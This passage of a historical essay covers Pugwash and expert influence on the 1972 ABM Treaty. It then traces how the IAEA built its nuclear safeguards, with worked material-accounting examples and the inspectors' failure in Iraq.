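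Participants spoke only for themselves, which the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes as a basic rule of every meeting since. The sessions took place behind closed doors, and between them the guests went boating, played croquet and ate lobster. Szilard wrote in *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted that August, that he valued the informal conversations, in which a man could listen and respond with a frown or a smile without having to say anything.

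The rule protected the Western scientists more than the Soviet ones. The Soviet state decided who could travel, and Alexander Topchiev was a senior official of the Academy of Sciences, so nobody expected him to contradict his government. But a Soviet guest with good connections could take an argument back to influential people.

Eaton had held other meetings at the same house in much the same format, and they did not always go well. In August 1956 he invited diplomats and scholars to discuss the Middle East. After three days of bitter argument, he called off the next day's sessions and took everyone out in a boat. The scientists probably found it easier to agree because some of their questions, such as how much harm fallout does, had technical answers.

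Eaton fully financed only the first three scientists' conferences. He publicly criticised American foreign policy and in 1958 compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television. Conservative writers then attacked Pugwash along with him, and one magazine called the meetings the "Hogwash Conferences". The organisers, who preferred quiet statements on narrow subjects, gradually distanced themselves from him. Rotblat, their secretary-general, wrote the standard early history, where Eaton appears mainly as a provider of money and hospitality. Much of what people later said about Pugwash's influence came from its own members, so it needs checking against what governments did at the time.

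### Pugwash and the test ban talks

The clearest link between Pugwash and the test ban negotiations is the proposal for sealed automatic seismographs, which American and Soviet scientists worked out at a conference in London in September 1962. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them.

This is good evidence that an idea from a private meeting could reach a head of government within months, but weak evidence that Pugwash helped produce the 1963 treaty, which did not use the seismographs. Pugwash members could reasonably claim to have kept the two sides talking, but the talks might have continued without them.

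Private contacts could also do harm. In the autumn of 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, discussed on-site inspections with Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. An American diplomat had a similar conversation with a Soviet diplomat. Soviet officials seem to have concluded that Washington would accept about three inspections a year. Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to offer three, then learned that the Americans still wanted eight or ten. The following spring he complained that the Americans had made him look foolish. Wiesner may have been exploring a compromise, but a Soviet official had good reason to treat a remark by the President's adviser as an offer.

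### How a defence can make both sides less safe

Pugwash had a better opportunity with missile defence, because the main American argument was hard to accept on first hearing. American arms control experts came to think that building anti-ballistic missiles, or interceptors, around cities could make a nuclear war more likely. Yet an interceptor kills nobody and destroys an incoming warhead before it lands, and a government that can protect its people from nuclear attack would seem to have a duty to do so.

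Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. A surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's missiles, leaving 200 for retaliation. If both governments regard 200 warheads on their cities as an intolerable loss, neither will attack. Now suppose A builds 150 interceptors to defend its cities, and assume, generously, that each stops one warhead.

| What B does | Warheads B fires | Warheads A stops | Warheads that reach A |
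|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes first with its whole force | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Retaliates after A has struck first | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The interceptors are of little use to A if B strikes first, but very useful if A has already destroyed most of B's missiles, because they can then stop three-quarters of what is left. B may therefore see them as preparation for an attack, even if A built them out of fear. In a crisis B also has a new reason to fire early, since 850 of its warheads would get through now, but only 50 if A struck first. Here a defensive weapon causes the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

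B can restore its position by building more missiles. To get 200 warheads through, 350 of its missiles must now survive an attack. If A can still destroy only 800, B needs 1,150 in total. A first strike by B would then land 1,000 warheads on A, as many as before A built any interceptors. If A also adds missiles, so that it can still destroy four in every five of B's, B needs 1,750 and could land 1,600 warheads on A.

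Or B could put three warheads on each missile. Its 200 surviving missiles would then carry 600 warheads. Of these, 450 would get through, more than twice as many as before A had a defence. But B would also have 3,000 warheads to aim at A's 1,000 missiles, so A would have more reason to fear a first strike. The United States developed missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences.

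This can happen even if the interceptors do not work. B's planners have to allow for the chance that they will, and A's planners cannot rely on them, so both sides buy more missiles.

The same calculation gives a different result if A puts its 150 interceptors around its missiles instead of its cities. When B attacks with 1,000 warheads, 850 get through and destroy 680 missiles, leaving A with 320 for retaliation instead of 200. A's cities are still exposed, so B's ability to retaliate is not weakened, and by the logic of deterrence this defence is fairly harmless. But interceptors and radars built for one purpose might be adapted to the other.

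Some experts rejected the argument. Donald Brennan, who had edited one of the founding books on arms control, supported missile defence and thought it wrong to leave a population deliberately exposed if an alternative existed. He also questioned whether an opponent would always build enough missiles to cancel a defence, as the theory assumes. If B could not afford the extra missiles, A's defence would make A safer from B, though B would be no safer from A.

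### From the Pentagon to Glassboro

No single person originated this idea. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler names Szilard as one of the first opponents of missile defence and credits him with influencing people who had better access to government than he did. A Pentagon study in 1964 estimated that the Soviet Union could offset an American defence for less than the defence would cost. McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had once considered a large system, but results like this turned him against it.

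Outsiders took the argument abroad. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the twelfth Pugwash conference, in Udaipur, India. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. That autumn Wiesner and Herbert York, the Pentagon's former head of research, made the related argument in *Scientific American* that more weapons were making both powers less secure. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called the article "dirty pool".

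Pugwash conferences were becoming too large for detailed work on one subject, so Doty set up a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament. It met for about ten years from 1965. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, led the Soviet side. Missile defence was one of the group's main subjects, and the same people could return to a disagreement over several meetings. Henry Kissinger took part before he became Nixon's national security adviser.

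The Soviet government was meanwhile building a missile defence. It paraded a large interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, in November 1964 and began to install a system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system in response. In January 1967 President Johnson called in the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs. He asked them whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy one. By York's account, they all said no.

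Johnson then tried to reach an agreement with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. He had McNamara explain why both countries should limit their defences, and Kosygin was angry. Kosygin regarded defence as moral and attack as immoral, and could not see why the Americans wanted to discuss defensive weapons before offensive ones. Three and a half years after Udaipur, the argument for limiting defences had apparently not convinced him.

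The experts had not fully convinced their own government either. Johnson faced an election and Republican complaints that he had left the country undefended. In September 1967 McNamara gave a long speech against defences that aimed to stop a Soviet attack, then announced a smaller system, Sentinel, to stop a Chinese attack. According to Adler, the plan was for fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. Scientists helped local groups to protest against interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 Nixon moved the system away from cities. The new version, Safeguard, would mainly protect American missiles, but it used the same components. The Senate let it go ahead that August by a single vote.

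Herman Kahn, a former RAND physicist, supported missile defence. He complained that about nine in ten of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed it, and he thought this had made the debate one-sided. His figure was a guess, but it suggests how well organised the opponents had become.

### The treaty

On 27 June 1968, a year after Glassboro, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. By then the Soviet negotiators were keen to limit defences, and for a time wanted an agreement on defences alone. The Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

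Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one near a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States closed its own site in North Dakota in 1976, a few months after declaring it fully operational.

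Soviet policy changed a great deal in ten years. In 1962 Gromyko suggested that the two powers might keep a small number of nuclear missiles and some defences against them during general disarmament. In 1972 his government agreed to give up nearly all such defences while each side kept well over a thousand missiles.

A separate agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile. Both countries then added thousands of warheads. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the treaty, because a missile with several accurate warheads makes striking first more attractive. The United States had begun to deploy such missiles in 1970 and did not want to give up its lead. The arms control experts had warned about this too, but neither government took their advice.

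### Adler's explanation

Adler attributes the treaty to an American epistemic community, the loose coalition of strategists and scientists that had formed by about 1960. He describes policy ideas as evolving, much as species do, through innovation, selection and diffusion. American experts developed the idea that rivals share an interest in stable forces. Officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations preferred it to both disarmament and nuclear superiority, and used it as the basis for negotiation. It then spread to Soviet scientists and officials through Pugwash, Doty's group and the talks themselves. By 1972 enough people on both sides accepted the idea for the two countries to write it into a treaty.

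Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that carried Adler's article, explains why governments might listen to such a group. Ministers facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are. They need experts to explain what causes what, and those experts can change what the ministers want as well as how they pursue it. This account fits nuclear strategy particularly well. Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start.

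Adler's account is most convincing on the treaty's content. Many pressures could have pushed the two governments towards an agreement, but few would have led them to agree to stay undefended. Somebody had to work out that this might be desirable, and the experts had done so before either country had a large missile defence system.

That timing also affects what the case can show about late expertise. The theorists came more than a decade too late for the decisions of 1945 and 1946, but they were early for missile defence, because both governments were still deciding whether to build it on a large scale. They were probably useful because changing technology kept raising new questions after they had learned how to think about the old ones.

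### Sceptics of expert influence

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis are much less impressed by scientists. Their essay *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* describes how Szilard, Bohr and others tried to influence American nuclear policy in the 1940s. Szilard and Bohr knew a great deal and could reach powerful people, but both failed. Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, access and good arguments are not enough, and that anyone who wants to reliably affect decisions has to be the one who makes them.

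This fits the history up to 1946 well, but as a general rule it rests on very few cases, all from a time when most of the scientists were new to politics. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that many other scientists tried to influence nuclear weapons policy and that some succeeded.

The ABM case supports Burja and Lerangis more than Adler's thesis might suggest. Wiesner and York had both held office, and McNamara was in office when he made the argument to Kosygin. Szilard, who never held such a post, mostly influenced policy through people like them. Yet when Johnson's advisers unanimously opposed a defence against Soviet missiles, he approved a smaller system for political reasons. A body of experts can train people for office and give them arguments to use there, an advantage Szilard and Bohr lacked in 1945, but the experts do not make the final decision.

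Rival explanations for Moscow's decision to sign do not require persuasion, and Adler himself lists several. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they saw that MIRVs were about to change the balance. They also wanted American recognition of their equal status, better relations with the West, and savings to spend on the civilian economy. Each explanation implies a prediction that can be partly tested against the record.

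| Explanation | What we should expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The Soviet Union limits its most expensive weapons | It limited defences but kept building costly offensive missiles |
| Parity | It refuses to talk until its missile force has nearly caught up | It was behind in 1967 and drew level around 1970, as the talks began |
| Fear of American technology | Its interest grows as an American defence comes closer | Gromyko spoke three days after the Senate voted to keep funding Sentinel |
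| Persuasion | Soviet officials use the stability argument in private, before they have another reason to | Scientists did so, but most of the leaders' private reasoning is still secret |

Supporters of missile defence cited the three days between the Senate's vote and Gromyko's speech as evidence that the Soviet Union negotiated because it feared the American system. They concluded that experts who opposed the system had nearly thrown away the leverage that made a limit possible. A decision of this size probably took longer than three days, but their general point is serious. Once the Americans seemed likely to build a better defence, even a Soviet leader who completely rejected arms control theory had reason to want a limit.

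Parity probably best explains why the talks began when they did. A government that agrees to limits while it is behind in missiles risks making its inferiority permanent, and by 1969 the Soviet Union no longer had this worry. But parity does not explain why Soviet negotiators were so interested in limiting defences. The Moscow system was expensive and Soviet engineers had doubts about it, which explains a little of their interest, but a country can stop building a poor system without signing a treaty.

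Haas recommends comparing policymakers in one country over time, and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The Soviet case allows the first comparison. If persuasion mattered, the stability argument should appear in Moscow before official policy changed, and we should be able to trace it from particular scientists to particular officials. If Soviet leaders cared only about cost or technology, the argument might appear afterwards, as a respectable justification for their decision. The dating is difficult because historians whom Adler cites disagree over whether Soviet military doctrine began to change at the end of 1966 or in 1964 and 1965. Either date would put the start of the change before Glassboro.

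### Evangelista's work in the Soviet archives

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Communist Party and Academy of Sciences records, memoirs and interviews to find out what Soviet scientists had done after they came home from meetings abroad. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he concludes that some of them accepted the case against missile defence and made that case in Moscow, so they did more than repeat the government's position to foreigners.

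The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967, a month after Glassboro. He urged it to accept the American proposal to limit defences and asked permission to discuss the subject in print. The leadership refused. The argument had therefore reached the top of the party about a year before Gromyko's speech, from a Soviet expert who could judge it for himself, but it did not change policy immediately.

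Evangelista attributes this to the closed, centralised Soviet state. Very few people could get a new idea to the leaders, because there was no free press or independent legislature to take it up. But if the leaders accepted the idea, hardly anyone could stop them from carrying it out. American experts were in nearly the opposite position. They could publish articles, testify to Congress and stir up voters in the suburbs of Boston, but a coalition of officers, senators and manufacturers could still defeat them.

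This pattern is clearer in the 1980s than in 1972. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had spent years in talks with American scientists, had direct access to Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 he arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council to put American seismographs near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades. American officials were not involved. A few contacts formed in the 1960s and 1970s became useful when a new leader wanted to change course.

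Evangelista's evidence is much better than the memories of Pugwash members because it includes records made at the time. Those records show scientists presenting the argument, but historians have seen far less of the discussions that matter most, in which the Politburo weighed it against the cost of the Moscow system and the prospect of an American one. The most defensible conclusion is that experts supplied an idea which Soviet leaders took up once they had other reasons to want an agreement. This agrees with Haas, who thinks the influence of expert networks depends heavily on the distribution of power between states.

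*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, examines cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse. It finds that scientists were most influential in the first chaotic years, when neither government had a settled policy, and that contacts made before the end of the Cold War were among the main reasons for the early successes. The network lost influence as Russian scientists lost their funding and official interests again took priority. People who want to be useful in such a period probably have to know each other before it begins.

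### Soviet and Chinese experts

The Soviet Union acquired its own specialists in American strategy during the same years. The Academy of Sciences had founded an institute for the world economy and international relations in 1956. In December 1967 it opened another to study the United States, under Georgy Arbatov. Retired officers worked there alongside civilians, and its researchers regularly attended private meetings with Americans.

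This second institute opened six months after Glassboro and six months before Gromyko's speech, so it can hardly have started the change in Soviet policy on missile defence. The physicists had taken up the argument before the institute opened, and the institute then helped to maintain and explain the new policy. In November 1971 V. V. Larionov published an article in its journal on how many weapons were "sufficient", and Adler notes that Gromyko later made the same point. A body of civilian experts therefore grew in the Soviet Union partly because the government had begun to negotiate and needed people who understood the other side.

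China took longer to develop arms control expertise. Chou Pei Yuan had signed the Pugwash statement seven years before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, but Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash meetings in about 1960 and did not return until the mid-1980s. During those years China had weapons designers but almost nobody who specialised in arms control. Even so, on the day of its first test it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and for decades it kept a force far smaller than either superpower's. Without an arms control institute, Mao and his successors reached much the same conclusion as Brodie and Viner, that a few surviving weapons would deter an attack. Poverty and political upheaval also limited what China could build.

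A Chinese arms control community began to form in the 1980s, about twenty years after China's first nuclear test. China had joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, and its diplomats needed technical advice. Physicists from the institute that designed China's warheads began to study verification, and some younger researchers trained at American universities. From 1988, a group of Chinese scientists held regular talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. When serious negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, China could send people who understood seismology and inspections, and it signed the treaty in 1996.

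This community needed about ten years to become useful, partly because it could learn from foreigners who had spent forty years on the subject. How much it changed Chinese policy is less clear. In 1996 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thought most of the change in China's arms control policy was adaptation to outside pressure, and he saw only limited signs that its leaders had come to see security differently. The test ban is the hardest case to explain this way, because China had tested far less than the United States or the Soviet Union and gave up more by stopping. Before signing, China carried out a last series of tests that its weapons scientists had argued for.

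## How the IAEA built a profession of nuclear inspectors

American, Soviet and Chinese arms control experts worked mainly on weapons their governments already had, while inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna had to check that other governments were not secretly making any. The agency opened in 1957 and made its first inspection in 1962. It took almost another decade to work out how to inspect a country's whole nuclear industry, and it still missed Iraq's bomb programme in the 1980s.

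### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower wanted to avoid another argument like the one over the Baruch Plan. On 8 December 1953 he proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it and supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. He said one advantage was that this could begin without "the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

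David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and worked there until 1981, writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four tasks in mind for the agency. The main one was to shrink American and Soviet stockpiles, through gifts of nuclear material, until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. None of the four was likely to be achieved soon when the agency opened in 1957.

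The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich says in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower was also trying to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks, and to draw public attention away from its military side. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, a summary of her 2022 history of the IAEA, calls the agency's mission paradoxical because spreading nuclear materials and know-how could help create the new nuclear powers it was supposed to prevent.

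Eighty-one countries approved the statute in October 1956. It gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only where a country had accepted inspection, usually in return for help. Thailand, prompted by the United States, proposed a clause that would let a country invite inspectors into its own plants. In an article for the IAEA Bulletin (1997), Fischer recalls that most delegates thought this naive because they believed no country in its right mind would inflict inspection on itself. The agency now relies on that clause for most of its inspections.

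The IAEA at first mainly promoted nuclear energy, because its members agreed on that but not on inspection. Many developing countries wanted reactors and training, but some had only just become independent and did not want foreigners examining their most advanced laboratories. In 1958 the agency had 161 trainees on fellowships and one safeguards official.

The United States, the IAEA's main sponsor, also undercut it. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States agreed in 1958 to supply reactors to Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, and to let Euratom carry out its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the agency's first Director General and a former congressman, sent angry telegrams to Washington. The American representative on the agency's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the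 IAEA finished". The State Department cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe, and it could point out that Euratom already had a safeguards system while the agency had none.

The deal kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly twenty years, including West Germany, the country whose nuclear industry worried the Soviet Union most. Soviet delegates therefore had no reason to help build up inspection and sided with its critics. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency postpone setting up a safeguards division. The board rejected this 17 to 6, and a month later Cole appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's director and only member.

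### From one small reactor to whole countries

The first safeguards covered a small research reactor in Japan and the uranium fuel that Canada had more or less donated for it. Both governments wanted to start inspections, but the board took several days to approve the terms in January 1959. At that rate, every minor agreement would have meant another long dispute, so the staff began to draft general rules.

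The board approved the first safeguards document in January 1961. It applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors. A companion document on inspectors followed in June. A country could refuse any inspector the agency proposed. It would get at least a week's notice of a visit and could choose the inspector's route and send an official along.

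IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to check the design of a Norwegian reactor that ran at almost no power. The United States also let them practise on four of its reactors.

In June 1963 the Soviet delegate told the IAEA's startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had come to regret helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the underlying reason for the Soviet position was West Germany's growing nuclear programme, though in 1963 nobody knew whether the agency would ever inspect that programme. The board extended the safeguards rules to reactors of any size in 1964 and replaced them with a clearer document in 1965. It added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

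| Year | Total staff | Regular budget | Safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 465 | $5.8 million | No inspections yet |
| 1965 | 648 | $7.9 million | Budget of $354,000 |
| 1970 | 1,081 | $12.3 million | Budget of $1.27 million, agreements covering 82 plants |
| 1975 | 1,280 | $32.2 million | About 480 samples analysed in laboratories |
| 2024 | About 2,500 | Roughly €400 million | More than 3,000 inspections |

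Safeguards took less than 5% of the IAEA's regular budget in 1965 and about 10% in 1970. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the size of the inspectorate at 350. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each. In 2024 they visited over 1,300 facilities, according to the agency's summary, reprinted in DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025).

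Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors had mostly checked single plants or shipments of fuel. The treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Forty-eight countries took part in a special committee that worked on a model agreement from June 1970 to March 1971. The board approved it in 1971, and the corrected text dates from 1972.

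The hardest argument was about how much inspectors could find out for themselves. Japan wanted them to check only that its national accounting system worked. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors make their own measurements, and won. In return, the industrial countries without nuclear weapons got routine inspections restricted to "strategic points" in each plant, agreed in advance. These limits on inspectors were tighter than those of 1965. The bargain fits Röhrlich's view that governments built the system from measures they would accept, even when stricter ones would have been harder to evade.

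Even then, the five Euratom countries without nuclear weapons and Japan would not ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. Their inspection agreements came into force only in 1977.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Inspectors can check most reactors by counting, because the fuel comes in separate, numbered assemblies. A reprocessing plant is much harder to check. Its operators dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, so inspectors have to account for liquid in pipes and tanks, and later for powder.

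They start from the operator's own figures. The plant is divided into material balance areas, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment and takes stock. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the resulting list gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the material. Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records, count the containers, and weigh or measure some of them. They also send samples to a laboratory. Then they work out the material unaccounted for:

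opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives another 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 7,940 kg. It should have 560 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 520 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

The agency compares such a gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need to make its first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The missing 40 kg is therefore enough for about five bombs. (Fischer notes that these values go back to a United Nations study of the 1960s, and that many people now think a moderately skilled country could manage with less.)

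But nobody need have taken anything. If the plant can measure its yearly throughput only to within 1%, an error of

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

is possible. That is ten significant quantities, so the inspectors can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, and the 40 kg tells them very little.

The situation may be worse if the 1% is a standard deviation, the usual measure of a typical error. Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm would then have to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. They would have a 95% chance of catching a diversion only if it was at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

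Taking stock every month helps inspectors detect sudden losses. Monthly throughput is about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, so on the same assumptions inspectors would probably notice if 22 kg disappeared at once. But if somebody took 6 kg every month, inspectors could still mistake the losses for measurement error. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel over the year, and inspectors could detect the diversion from the annual total. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month, and taking stock more often doesn't remove it.

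Inspectors therefore also monitor the routes by which material could leave. They put numbered seals on stores and containers, and do not have to measure the contents again if a seal is intact. Cameras record whether anybody has moved a cask or opened a hatch between visits. Mayhew and colleagues note that the 1971 model agreement provided explicitly for both. At a large reprocessing plant, inspectors may stay on site while it runs, take their own samples, and compare the building with its declared design to look for hidden pipes. These measures do not reduce the 80 kg error, but they make it harder for a government to remove the plutonium without leaving some other trace.

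Inspectors also have to arrive soon enough. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Military attacks that June had damaged some of Iran's plants, and the agency was still trying to negotiate access to them.

### Where the methods and people came from

Most of these methods came from countries with nuclear industries, which already kept accounts of their plutonium and enriched uranium because both materials were dangerous and very expensive. The new problem for the agency was checking accounts kept by a government that might be lying.

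In August and September 1967, ten inspectors tried this at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. They followed ten tons of used fuel from an American power station through the plant and accounted for all but 0.3% of the material. This was a good result for a first attempt, but 0.3% of 8,000 kg of plutonium would still be 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

From 1967 to 1969 the agency brought in outside experts to plan the inspection of a whole country, and they developed the material balance area. Many of the other concepts in the model agreement came from Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. West Germany knew it would be inspected under the treaty, and Häfele wanted a system that relied more on instruments and less on inspectors walking around West German plants. Häfele and Wirtz were real experts, but their work also served West Germany's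 interest in restricting the inspectors' access.

In 1966 the physicist Robert Keepin, who had recently worked at the IAEA in Vienna, founded a safeguards research programme at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. His group worked mainly on measuring nuclear material without opening the container. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which reveal its mix of isotopes. Some of those isotopes also split spontaneously and release two or more neutrons at almost the same moment. An inspector could count these neutrons with a detector to measure how much of those isotopes was present, then use the isotope mix to calculate the total plutonium. This gave an answer on the spot, without waiting for chemical analysis. Los Alamos later trained many of the agency's inspectors to use such instruments.

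The IAEA's own research contracts came to little more than $100,000 by 1970. The countries that did the research, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and West Germany, paid most of the cost. The agency held its first training course for inspectors in 1969 and finished its own safeguards laboratory, outside Vienna, in 1975.

The inspectors relied heavily on the weapons programmes and industries they were meant to supervise, so they did not have to do all the research themselves. This partly addressed the worry of Lilienthal's board that inspectors would fall behind the science.

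### The failure in Iraq

On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device while an IAEA inspector, Dimitri Perricos, was in the country. He wondered why people at his hotel were smirking at him until he saw the front pages of the newspapers (Reyes 2024, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*). The plutonium came from a research reactor that was not under the agency's safeguards, and India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the inspectors had no right to inspect the reactor.

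Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The site also had more than 80 other structures, some of which housed important parts of a bomb programme. A high earth bank hid much of the site from the entrance, and the IAEA's 1971 rules limited routine inspections to buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

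Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, and that April the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and let the agency inspect without restriction. In June Iraq refused inspectors entry to a site, and they saw lorries carrying away parts of machines for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi officials held another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents they had found. By the end of October the agency had evidence of three secret enrichment programmes and of work on a bomb design. The effort had apparently begun in 1981. It employed many thousands of people, and by some estimates would have cost over $10 billion in an industrial country.

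Weapons designers from four nuclear powers studied the captured documents in April 1992 and thought Iraq had been at least three years from finishing a bomb. But Fischer concedes that without the war the agency might not have discovered the programme until Iraq openly showed that it had a weapon.

The accounting had worked as designed, but it covered only the material Iraq had declared. Inspectors found no significant diversion of that material because the secret enrichment programmes did not use it. Fischer calls the agency's earlier focus on accounting "mufomania", after the initials of "material unaccounted for". He says that during the late 1970s and 1980s, experts argued at length about whether inspectors could safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan, but gave much less attention to the possibility that a government would secretly build a separate plant.

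Fischer adds that officials had speculated about secret plants since the 1960s but considered them a matter for intelligence agencies. The model agreement did allow "special inspections" at undeclared places, but the agency had never used this power before the Gulf War, and without intelligence it would have had little idea where to go. Fischer was a senior official for most of this period and has some reason to defend his colleagues, but the text of the agreement supports him on the legal point. In practice, habits and expectations were narrower than the agreement's wording.

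The accounting rules also had a simpler fault. Iraq held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for a bomb, split between two reactors on the same site. The agency based the frequency of its inspections on the amount in each reactor, so it inspected only twice a year. Using the total would have at least doubled the frequency and required no new science or treaty. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had planned to seize all this fuel straight after an inspection and make a single weapon.

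### The Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Hans Blix, the Director General, told the board that inspectors could uncover secret work if they had access to intelligence, the right to visit suspect sites at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. North Korea soon tested all three. In 1992 it declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this in a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations. American satellite photographs showed two hidden buildings that probably held nuclear waste. When Blix demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

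The inspectors had learned a great deal since Iraq, and within months they found that North Korea's declaration was false. But they could not make North Korea open the buildings they wanted to inspect, and the Security Council did little more than ask it to comply. The United States eventually negotiated a freeze of the North Korean programme that delayed the inspection for years.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. It supplements countries' existing agreements and requires them to report much more, including work on equipment such as enrichment machinery even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site. They can also take environmental samples, such as dust or water, which may contain traces of enriched uranium or plutonium from undeclared work. The agency had begun taking such samples in Iraq in 1991.

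The protocol applies only in countries that accept it. According to IAEA figures for 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought it into force. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For almost all the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### Lead times

| Working capability | Year | Years after the agency's founding |
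|---|---|---|
| Safeguards division with one official | 1958 | 1 |
| General rules for small reactors | 1961 | 4 |
| First inspection | 1962 | 5 |
| Trial at a reprocessing plant | 1967 | 10 |
| First training course for inspectors | 1969 | 12 |
| Model agreement for a whole country | 1971 | 14 |
| Own safeguards laboratory | 1975 | 18 |
| Agreements in force with Euratom and Japan | 1977 | 20 |
| Environmental sampling, first used in Iraq | 1991 | 34 |
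| Additional Protocol | 1997 | 40 |

A shortage of trained people explains little of the delay before 1963. Even with fifty trained inspectors in 1957, the IAEA would have had almost nowhere to send them. Once the Soviet Union changed its mind, the board agreed on rules for large reactors in less than a year and on a nearly complete set of rules in about five years.

The IAEA's lack of preparation did some harm in 1958. It had no working inspection system to offer, while Euratom did, so Cole had a weak case to put to the American government. The government probably would have favoured Euratom anyway, for reasons unrelated to inspection.

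The years of small inspections became more clearly useful after 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its first members six months from its entry into force in March 1970 to start negotiating safeguards agreements, and another eighteen months to conclude them. The agency could draft a model agreement in time because it already had experienced inspectors, the West Valley trial and three years of work on how to inspect a whole country. France and China had tested their first bombs by then, and neither would have let inspectors stop it, but most of the countries the treaty was meant to restrain had not yet built a bomb.

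## What expertise from before 1945 contributed, and what its absence cost

In the table below, "useful result" means the first result that a government acted on or adopted as policy. Test detection has two rows because detecting airborne debris and identifying underground explosions required different methods and came thirteen years apart.

| Case | Need first stated | Serious funding | First useful result | Years after 1945 |
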